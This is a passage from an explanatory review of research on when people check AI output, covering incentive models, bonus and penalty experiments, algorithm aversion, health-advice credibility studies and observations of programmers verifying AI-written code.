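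Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which he had objective scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which type they had. Recruiters with better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with weaker AI, who spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters. Because Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random and recorded time and effort as well as decisions, his study supports the cost-benefit account more strongly than data only on how often recruiters followed the AI would. It doesn't show that recruiters calculated whether checking was worthwhile, since people may also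 relax out of habit when a system rarely errs.

An employer could try to restore effort by paying for correct results, but Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. A reviewer's effort affects the result only when the AI is wrong. If she earns a fixed sum per correct answer, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Suppose her chance of correcting an error equals her effort e, which costs her e²/2 points. To get her to catch half the errors, the employer must offer 5 points per correct answer if the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 if it errs 1% of the time. The employer would pay this for almost every answer, including all those the AI had already gotten right. More elaborate schemes have the same problem if they depend only on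 whether answers are correct.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for catching them. In the same example, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 would make the reviewer catch half of the errors, no matter how rarely the AI makes its own. The bonus would average a quarter of a point per task. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Otherwise, she could save her effort for the tasks with a bonus.

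Yin and colleagues extend earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call the rising cost of vigilance the "human-AI contracting paradox". *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports their conclusion that an organization may rationally prefer a less reliable AI, or do without oversight and accept occasional failures. They also find that oversight costs less when people can predict where the AI will fail.

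In the worked example, if the AI is 95% accurate and its errors could be anywhere, the worker checks nothing. But suppose all five errors in 100 tasks fall among ten tasks of a recognizable kind. Half of those ten answers are wrong, so she would check them with an effort of about 0.91, catch 65% of the errors, and rightly leave the other 90 tasks unchecked.

### Whose loss counts

The worker weighs her own gains and losses, but her institution usually has more at stake and bears only part of her effort. In the example by Huang and colleagues, the institution gains 14 from a right result, loses 12 from a wrong one, and counts her effort at 30% of its value.

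With these figures and an AI that is 95% accurate, the institution would want the worker to check with an effort of 0.75 and catch 60% of the errors. With a loss of only 6, she checks nothing, because most of the benefit of checking would go to someone else, not because she is careless or mistaken about the AI. Harm to outsiders, such as the football supporters banned from the match in Birmingham, affects her checking only if she cares about it or someone holds her accountable for it. A task can therefore be high-stakes for an institution or the public but low-stakes for the person reading the AI's answer.

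The paper contains no experiment on whether workers behave this way, but Huang and colleagues fit the model to records of a clinician diagnosing chest X-rays. The clinician got 44.7% of 38 cases entirely right alone and 39.5% with help from an AI, which got 36.8% entirely right. They infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But they derive the clinician's stakes by assuming that the level of checking was already optimal, so the fit can't test whether it was.

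### Mazes, explanations and bonuses

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran an early experimental test of the cost-benefit model in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explaining an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance. The researchers suspected that reading those explanations took about as much work as doing the task, so people had no easy way to check the answer.

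In five studies, 731 participants recruited online had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could spot the error by tracing the route.

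Study 1 tested the effect of maze difficulty with 340 people. Those who saw only the AI's suggestion followed more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy mazes, where people could quickly find the exit anyway, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too but did not find one.

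The next two studies changed how easy the explanation was to check. Directions in words ("left, up, right, up") are much harder to follow than a line, and people who received them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route. They did no better than people who received no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the researchers colored the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw it.

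In Study 4, 114 participants each solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But at least for these amounts, making the check easier by highlighting the route had a larger effect than raising the bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models).

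In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning less for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower sum after each choice to estimate how much pay people would give up for an explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. This supports the idea that people value help according to the effort it saves.

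The difficulty results may partly reflect an inability to check the AI's suggestion rather than a decision to save effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only those medium and hard mazes that at least one of six test solvers had failed, so some participants may have tried to check, got lost and fallen back on the suggestion. The researchers measured which exit people chose, but not whether they traced the route.

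It is also unclear how well the results carry over to text. Before the maze studies, the team preregistered two similar ones in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They found no large effect and stopped early. They think the longer passages, which were meant to be harder, were too easy to skim. An invented fact in a chatbot's explanation is also harder to spot than a highlighted route that runs into a wall. Later experiments have had people use chatbots and paid them for correct answers.

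### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the worker knows how often the AI is wrong. Real users have to guess, and their checking depends on the guess. If the worker in the example believes that an AI with 65% accuracy is right 95% of the time, she checks nothing and lets through 35 errors per 100 tasks instead of 15. Higher stakes could lead her to check, but if she believed the AI to be 99% accurate, even a loss of 60 would not be enough. Huang and colleagues extend the model to include wrong beliefs. They find that overestimating the AI widens the range of workers who get worse results with it, while underestimating it leads more people to keep working by hand and miss some of the gains.

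The worker in the model may miss an error, but she also never rejects a correct answer, so the only downside of checking is the effort it takes. In practice, people do reject correct answers. In preparing the X-ray data, Huang and colleagues removed the 4.9% of cases in which a clinician appeared to have overruled a correct AI.

The model's largest omission may be people who never notice that they have a choice. The worker in the model always compares checking with not checking. Someone who reads "10 cents" as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem and feels no doubt doesn't make that comparison, and may not think of what she stands to lose. Vasconcelos and colleagues allow for subconscious weighing, so the model doesn't require deliberate calculation. But a person still has to register the stakes of a particular answer in some way before they can change what she does. The effort of checking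 alone can't easily explain why lawyers file invented citations without a quick search, despite the risk to their careers.

People also don't always respond to time limits as the model predicts. In another extension, Huang and colleagues find that a tight time limit leads some workers to accept the AI's output without checking it. But in Shaw and Nave's study, a 30-second limit did not lead people to follow more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

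## Experiments that pay people to be right

If people skip checking because it isn't worth the effort, paying them for correct answers should make them check more. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher bonus led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions. Experiments with chatbots and written text have had weaker results. In some, people with money at stake depended less on wrong advice, though most still followed it. In others, the money brought no clear benefit.

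### Ten cents an answer

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. For instance, they asked what Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered that it was a 2007 Fiat 500 and explained how well the car suited her character.

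The researchers measured how often people suspend judgment, meaning they decline to answer because they don't know. The first experiment had 314 participants and offered no bonus. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The live chatbot had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

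Studies 2, 3 and 4 added financial stakes for about half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer. Everyone also received a base payment of 30 pence. In Studies 2 and 3, people in the AI groups could request advice on each question. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search results. Each cell in the table below gives the figure without money at stake, then the figure with it.

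| | Study 2 (812 people) | Study 3 (843 people) | Study 4 (853 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Correct, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Requests for advice, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Advice always shown |

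In Study 2, money did not reliably change how often people declined to answer. The researchers explained the payment only once, at the start, and asked people to rate their confidence after every answer, which may have encouraged guessing. In Study 3, they dropped the ratings and repeated the payment rule with every question. People then declined more often, with or without AI. Those with AI also asked for its advice less often and got more answers right.

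Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more questions, but that this effect would be weaker when AI was available. None of the three studies confirmed the prediction. In Study 3, money raised the share of questions declined by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The relative increase was larger with AI, because people with AI rarely declined when no money was at stake. Even with money at stake, they declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 32% for people who had neither AI nor money at stake.

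The gain in accuracy could come from asking the AI less or from rejecting more of its answers. If people in Study 3 who didn't ask did as well as those who had no AI, asking less often would account for a little under half of the gain. In Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, yet accuracy still doubled, so people must have rejected more wrong answers. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so we can't tell whether they relied on their memory of the films or searched the web.

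Without money at stake, people with AI got 7% to 11% of answers right, about the same as if they had copied every AI answer. Of the 18 stored answers, one (a green turtle) matches an answer the researchers accepted as correct, and another (a white uniform with blue trim) partly matches one. Copying all 18 would therefore give a score of 6% to 11%, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform.

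### When answering seems worth the risk

Under this payment rule, people with AI lost more money than people without it. With money at stake in Study 3, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got the other 76% wrong. Under the stated rule, that works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, nearly as much as the base payment. People without AI lost about 3 cents on average. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining all six questions.

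But the participants didn't know that the AI was almost always wrong. With equal gains and losses, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. If those ratings reflect how likely they thought they were to be right, people with AI had good reason to answer, and people without it often had good reason to decline. People with AI believed it too much, but they may have weighed the gains and losses sensibly.

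Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but participants couldn't have known how unreliable, because they never learned which model it was or whether their answers were right. When the researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the question about Monica's car but often got the others right. Someone used to such chatbots could reasonably expect good advice.

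Raising the gain and the loss equally doesn't change the break-even point. At $10 gained or lost per question, people should still answer if they are more than 50% sure. The break-even point rises only if a mistake costs more than a correct answer earns. If it costs nine times as much, people should decline unless they are at least 90% sure. Many real decisions are lopsided in this way, since one more correct detail in a report helps its writer little, while an invented one can do serious harm.

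Larger sums would still give someone who is 75% sure more reason to look up the answer first.

### Pay together with feedback

Shaw and Nave found a larger effect in Study 3 of their experiments with a rigged chatbot, but that study added feedback as well as pay. They randomly divided 450 people recruited online into two groups to solve the reasoning problems. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got no bonus or feedback. Both groups could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which measured how well they did alone.

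| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's correct answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved problems where the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved problems where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the problem without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only problems on which people opened the chatbot. With a bonus and feedback, people rejected its wrong answers about twice as often and followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they didn't simply become suspicious of everything it wrote. They still followed its wrong answers 57.7% of the time.

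In the Wharton Executive Education article, Nave proposes that a good AI system should help people when it is right and not harm them when it is wrong. We can see whether the bonus and feedback brought people closer to this standard by comparing their results on problems where the chatbot was wrong with their results without it. Shaw and Nave don't report this comparison, so we calculate it below from their figures.

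Without a bonus or feedback, the share of problems people solved was 11.7 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. With a bonus and feedback, the gap grew to 18.7 points. People did better both with a wrong chatbot and without one, but they improved more without one. The benefit of a correct chatbot shrank from 26.1 points to 16.8 because people had become better at solving the problems themselves.

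The 7-point increase in the shortfall may be due to chance. The unaided figures rest on only one problem per person, and the paper's standard errors imply that the true change could be anything from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of about 17. The study therefore supports the claim that people overrode more wrong answers, but it offers no evidence that a wrong chatbot did them less harm compared with working alone.

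People who used the chatbot often remained the most vulnerable to its errors. When the chatbot was wrong, the share of problems solved rose with a bonus and feedback from 26.8% to 40.6% among people who opened it at least twice, and from 41.9% to 59.9% among those who opened it once or never. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People rated their confidence about as high on problems where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right, so there was little sign that they could tell when it had misled them. The bonus and feedback did not reliably change their confidence.

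It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the money, because Shaw and Nave did not test the bonus and the feedback separately. Someone who copies the chatbot's answer of "10 cents" for the price of the ball immediately learns that it is wrong. She now knows that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the problems are trickier than they look, so she has reason to think harder about the next one even without a bonus. Outside a laboratory, people who accept an invented fact may not find out for months, if ever.

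### A penalty for wrong answers

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested whether the threat of losing money changes how people use AI advice. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, and participants never learned whether their answers were right.

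The main experiment had 85 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Forty expected a fixed payment, and the other 45 expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake. For eight reviews, a mistake cost 80 cents out of a possible $2, and for the other eight it cost 10 cents out of a possible $1.

The results are less clear than the paper's original title, which states that performance pressure "improves" AI-assisted decision making. People facing the 80-cent penalty switched from a wrong answer to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay, but they were no better at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. People facing the 10-cent penalty were worse at this than those on fixed pay. Haduong and Smith's statement that higher stakes helped people discount poor advice therefore rests on comparing the 80-cent penalty with the 10-cent penalty, not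 with fixed pay.

Accuracy barely differed either. People were right 48% of the time on fixed pay and 49% with penalties, about what they would have scored by guessing. Those facing penalties changed more of their answers after seeing the advice (16.3% against 11.6%), which suggests that the penalties made them rely on the AI somewhat more. In a further experiment with 76 workers, the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict. The benefit of the larger penalty was then no longer statistically significant, and people facing the smaller one again gave up more of their correct answers.

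The penalties may also have been a poor incentive for such a difficult task. With the larger penalty, three mistakes erased the $2 bonus, and someone guessing on all eight reviews would make at least three about 86% of the time. With the smaller penalty, a person could get all eight wrong and still keep 20 cents.

People considered the advice for slightly longer when the penalty was larger (an average of 69 seconds, compared with 63), but the difference was not statistically significant. The samples were small, partly because the researchers rejected about three quarters of submissions for reasons such as failing attention checks and using AI to answer written questions. Haduong and Smith later gave the paper a more neutral title, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which fits these mixed results better.

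### A bonus for checking facts

Hotel reviews give readers little to check, but participants in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) could search the web while judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Some had no other help. Others also saw either an AI fact-checker's full output, including its reasoning and verdict, or only its search results and the quotations it had selected. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker's verdict was right for about 60% of them.

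In the bonus experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not reliably improve accuracy in any group. People who had no help were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Accuracy went from 73.3% to 72.4% for those who saw only search results and quotations, and also fell slightly for those who saw the full output.

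Among people who worked without help, accuracy on sentences that the AI misjudged rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus, an improvement that the averages don't show. These sentences were harder for people too, so the extra effort seems to have helped where it was most needed.

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did not improve in the same way. On sentences the AI misjudged, their odds of being right were a little under half those of people without help when neither group had a bonus, and about a third when both did. Their accuracy was about 40% in both cases, based on a rough conversion from the odds. Jain and colleagues conclude that the bonus did not reduce overreliance.

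The bonus also slowed people down by about the same amount whether or not they saw AI output. So people who saw the verdict did respond to the money, but the extra time did not help them catch the AI's mistakes. They may have spent it reading the AI's reasoning more closely instead of looking for other evidence, though the study did not test this.

The design has weaknesses. A bonus for reaching 80% gives little incentive to people who expect to fall well short or to pass easily. Participants had already heard why accurate ratings matter and that the AI could make mistakes, so some may have been trying hard without a bonus. The groups with AI help also did the bonus experiment a week after the group without AI help.

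### Why the results differ

Feedback probably explains part of the large effect in Shaw and Nave's study. Their participants saw that the chatbot made mistakes, while participants in the film experiments had to rely on their own knowledge. A larger bonus makes a suspected mistake more important, but someone who believes that an AI is nearly always right has little reason to check it unless feedback corrects that belief.

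Money also helps only if people can find the mistake. Under the cost-benefit model, a higher reward makes almost no difference when the chance of catching a mistake is close to zero. The people who judged hotel reviews for Haduong and Smith did no better than guessing, so extra care probably gained them little. In contrast, people can check a maze by tracing the route or a reasoning problem by working out the answer.

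But the study by Jain and colleagues shows that being able to find the answer isn't always enough. People without help benefited from the extra effort, but people who could see the AI's verdict did not. In Shaw and Nave's figures, the bonus and feedback also improved unaided work more than work with a chatbot that was wrong. In both studies, people who tried harder still did much worse with bad advice than without it.

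On the film questions in Studies 3 and 4, however, money reduced the gap in accuracy between people with AI and people without it by about a third. People without AI could hardly improve by trying harder, because they either remembered a detail such as the color of a uniform or didn't, while people with AI could improve by trusting their own memory more. Whether money narrows the gap therefore depends partly on how much it helps people without AI, and a study that doesn't include such a group can't measure this.

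The effect of a bonus also depends on what it rewards. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment that paid people for solving tasks themselves instead of taking the AI's answer. Participants relied on the AI in 50.5% of cases without this bonus and in 13.0% when every task carried it. But reliance also fell in cases where the AI was better than people, from 73.4% to 29.7%. One participant said they would solve a task themselves for the bonus "even if the AI's recommendation was correct".

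A second version of that bonus took the AI's confidence into account. It reduced overall reliance almost as much, to 19.9%, but people still relied on the AI in 52.3% of the cases where it was better than people. Both versions led people to reject some advice that would have helped them, because the payment rule made doing so profitable.

### From cents to real stakes

Small payments can change how readily people accept AI answers. In the film experiments, 10 cents led people to ask for less advice and reject more of it. Since the advice was the same with and without payment, the change must have come from the participants.

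A result in which money makes no difference is harder to interpret, because the sum may have been too small to justify the time. Haduong and Smith promised their participants a wage of $20 an hour. The difference between a right and a wrong answer about a film was 20 cents, which pays for 36 seconds of work at that rate. If someone needs a minute to look up the answer, her time is worth more than the 20 cents. The same person might well spend an hour checking an answer if a mistake could cost her $5,000.

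This objection applies less to the fact-checking study, where the bonus equaled an hour's pay and people did slow down. More money might have slowed them further, but they would still have had the AI's mistaken reasoning in front of them, so the extra effort might not have helped them catch its errors.

Online participants also face only one kind of stake, a small change in their own pay. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether larger sums or a threat to people's reputation would bring back more "I don't know" answers. Their experiments also can't show how people would respond to an AI that is usually right, since theirs was almost always wrong. A more reliable AI would have given participants more reason to trust it, and rejecting its advice would have led to more wrong answers.

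## Serious consequences: avoiding the AI, checking it or deferring to it

A mistake about chest pain can kill someone, and a mistake in a criminal case can send the wrong person to prison. Payment experiments, where a wrong answer might lose someone a 10-cent bonus, provide little evidence about decisions like these. Their results were mixed, and Introzzi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise found that higher economic stakes tended to slow people down without making them noticeably more accurate.

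Someone with chest pain decides whether to ask a chatbot and, if she does, whether to believe its answer, perhaps after checking it. Studies often treat both decisions as "trust", but the two have different effects. If she doesn't ask, she avoids the chatbot's errors but also misses its correct answers, so not asking helps only if she has something better to turn to. Checking lets her keep the correct answers and reject some of the wrong ones, but it takes effort and can fail. Someone who usually avoids AI for serious matters may still believe its answer when she does use it.

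### Choosing a less reliable human

"Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that people showed more of it when more was at stake. They had expected less, because people think harder about important decisions.

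In their experiment, 143 students at a German university each imagined running a business that offered one of six services. They rated how serious the situation was, then chose whether a computer program or human experts would carry out the service, knowing that the program succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine whether it did, they drew a card from a pack of ten, which had seven winning cards if they had chosen the program and six if they had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service.

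| Service | Average rating of seriousness (0–10) | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 46% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 55% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 39% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 25% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 24% |

In the three services with potentially serious consequences, 49.3% of students chose the experts, compared with 29.2% in the other three. Each extra point in a student's own rating of seriousness lowered the chance of choosing the program by 3.9 percentage points, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.3.

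Filiz and colleagues call this the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people most often reject the better option where failure does the most harm. As a rough estimate from their figures, if real services had these success rates, the students' choices would cause about five more failures per 100 serious cases and three more per 100 trivial ones than always using the program. Although these rates are close, the extra failures in serious cases would include missed tumors and car crashes rather than bland meals and dull dates.

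However, nobody's scan or criminal case actually depended on the students' choices, and acting on a belief that a human should decide such things cost them only 40 cents. The students may also have had doubts from outside the experiment, since they were used to computerized weather forecasts but not to driverless taxis. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of splitting the six services into two groups of three. The split by seriousness produced the clearest difference (p = 0.014), but a split by how widely businesses already use algorithms came close (p = 0.056). The two splits overlap, because dating and weather services are both low in seriousness and widely automated.

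A better test would vary the stakes within a single service, for instance by comparing scans for a deadly disease with scans for a minor one. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. They also cite an earlier study in which Renier and colleagues described algorithms making errors with larger or smaller consequences and found no effect on algorithm aversion.

The students in this experiment never saw the program's output, so they could not check it for errors. They also knew that the program was better than the experts. Chatbot users rarely know how the chatbot compares with the alternatives, and avoiding it is sensible if the alternatives are more accurate, as they were in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

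### When advice sounds wrong

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) studied how people judge advice they have already read. In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The researchers attributed the same advice to a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

In the low-risk conversation, a person trying to lower their cholesterol asked about eating eggs. In the high-risk one, a person with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. About half the participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room. The others read surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The surprising advice was also medically accurate.

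Participants rated the advice's credibility from 1 to 5. Surprising advice scored 0.20 points lower than expected advice in the low-risk conversation and 0.48 points lower in the high-risk one. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible overall (3.53) than ChatGPT's (3.21) or the AI nurse's (3.13). But the effect of risk did not differ significantly between the three sources, so higher stakes did not make people especially wary of AI.

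The published averages imply that people found expected advice about equally credible in both conversations, rating it roughly 3.4 when the risk was low and 3.5 when it was high. Their ratings of surprising advice fell from about 3.2 to 3.0. So people were more skeptical in the high-risk conversation, but only of advice that sounded wrong. This skepticism offers little protection against fabricated claims, which usually sound right.

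In this experiment, participants directed their extra skepticism at correct advice, but they may have had a good reason. If the advice about acid reflux is wrong, the patient could die of an untreated heart attack, whereas she would lose some time and money on an unnecessary trip to the emergency room. It makes sense to demand more evidence for the reassuring answer. The experiment can't distinguish this reasoning from a gut reaction, because the expected advice about chest pain was also the cautious advice. It also used only one conversation at each level of risk, so any other difference between the conversations about eggs and chest pain could have affected the ratings.

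The study did not include clearly wrong advice. Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, quotes Landrum's warning that the team studied how people evaluate health advice, not whether they can tell when AI advice is wrong.

Su's 2026 University of Washington student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, examined what makes people willing to follow AI advice at different levels of risk. Su had 227 American adults read about a woman named Anna who asked a chatbot for help with either a security alert or wearing a mask on the bus. Su varied the risk Anna faced and whether the chatbot's reply was warm or businesslike. Participants then rated how competent and caring the AI seemed, and how likely they would be to follow its advice in Anna's place.

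People who found the AI more caring were more willing to follow its advice when the risk was low, but not when it was high. People who found it more competent were more willing to follow its advice at both levels of risk. This link looked stronger at high risk, but the difference could be due to chance.

This does not establish that people judge an AI more rationally when more is at stake. Participants had only a short transcript to go on, so their ratings of competence were impressions of how professional and careful the AI seemed, and a chatbot can seem both while making things up. The scenarios also differed in more than risk. Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-risk scenario and a college student in the low-risk one. In the high-risk mask scenario, other passengers had started wearing masks again, which made the chatbot's advice to wear one more obviously sensible. Participants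 also reported what they would do without having to do it.

### What people say about checking

Many people say they check AI output more when a mistake would matter more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used chatbots, 38% said they always verify the answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said their checking depends on the possible consequences of an error. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

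Another participant said they were more likely to check an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they knew too little to judge the answer, or if it seemed illogical. The first two reasons fit the cost-benefit model. The third would not prompt them to check a fabricated claim that seems logical.

These answers may overstate how much people check. Some participants who said they always verify also admitted to relying uncritically on AI-generated summaries. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email. Other surveys, such as F-Secure's, have found less checking. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees reported relying on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

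In a 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues asked knowledge workers about their critical thinking when using AI. According to Blanchard and colleagues, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. A survey like this can't show that confidence in the AI causes people to think less critically. People may feel confident in the AI because they use it for tasks it does well.

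For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI. The users said that how closely they checked its output depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said that they would not directly use AI output for a "high-priority or high-value" task. Another checked the AI's work closely at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

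Only some of the reduced checking was deliberate. One interviewee said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Another noticed a lapse only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People can't report lapses that they never notice, so even honest survey answers may describe how people intend to check rather than how they actually do.

### What they do when researchers watch

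Dissanayake and colleagues then observed 36 programmers as they each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the six tasks, the code contained an error that the study's automated checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one thing to evaluate the code beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look for problems. Most of these programmers could therefore truthfully have told a survey that they had verified the code.

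They also rated how thoroughly they had checked each task. When a participant gave a higher rating than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. Ratings were also higher on tasks where participants fixed the hidden error (4.14 out of 5) than on those where they did not (3.49). But people who gave high ratings in general had not necessarily checked more than people who gave low ones. So someone who says "I checked this more carefully than usual" may well be right, but when 38% of people in a survey say that they always verify, we can't tell from their answers whether they check more than everyone else.

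This doesn't disprove the claim that people check more when the stakes are high, because the study did not vary the stakes. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and added, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." That may be true, but extra checks help only if they can reveal errors, and rerunning an example that the code already handles correctly won't reveal any.

### Having to answer for the result

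People may also take more care when they expect to answer for their decisions, an expectation psychologists call accountability. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites research in which accountability reduced certain biases and encouraged more complex thinking. Much accountability research concerns people dealing with other people, but some experiments have tested accountability in people using automated aids.

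In one of them, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors due to automation bias. This suggests that at least some people who follow a faulty aid could notice the problem if they had more reason to look.

The results for professional pilots were less clear. When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots in their flight scenarios that they would be accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also examined whether people felt accountable.

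A feeling of accountability is harder to interpret than an instruction, because the researchers did not assign it. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more, in which case trying to make other pilots feel responsible might achieve little. Mosier and colleagues also found this pattern only in an analysis after the experiment. The instruction may have failed simply because airline pilots already answer for the safety of their passengers, so an experimenter's request to justify their decisions added little.

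Accountability can't make up for a lack of knowledge, either. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, one programmer accepted the agent's code after running tests and explained, "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation". Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, but beginners were not correspondingly less confident. An employer could hold a beginner responsible for such code, but the beginner would still need help judging it. Even people with the skills to check AI output don't always do so under threat of professional sanctions, as shown by lawyers who submitted citations that AI had invented.

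### The comparison that is missing

None of this research directly tests whether people are more likely to check the same AI answer when an error would do more harm. Blanchard and colleagues note that studies of skepticism about high-risk subjects usually cover only one subject, such as medicine. If participants in a medical study check carefully, we can't tell whether the subject made them careful, because the study has no less risky subject for comparison.

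Landrum and colleagues compared a riskier health question with a less risky one, but they measured how credible people found accurate advice, not whether people checked it. Filiz and colleagues compared six services but gave participants no output to evaluate. In both studies, the topic changed with the level of risk, and so did what people already knew and expected.

A better experiment would keep the answer the same and change only its consequences. Suppose a chatbot states that a teaspoon holds 15 milliliters, when it holds about 5. One group needs the figure for a cake and another for a child's medicine. Both groups see the same sentence and can look up the figure equally easily, so any difference in checking would come from what they need it for. Researchers could record separately whether people doubt the answer, check it and rely on it, and could include correct answers as well as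 wrong ones.

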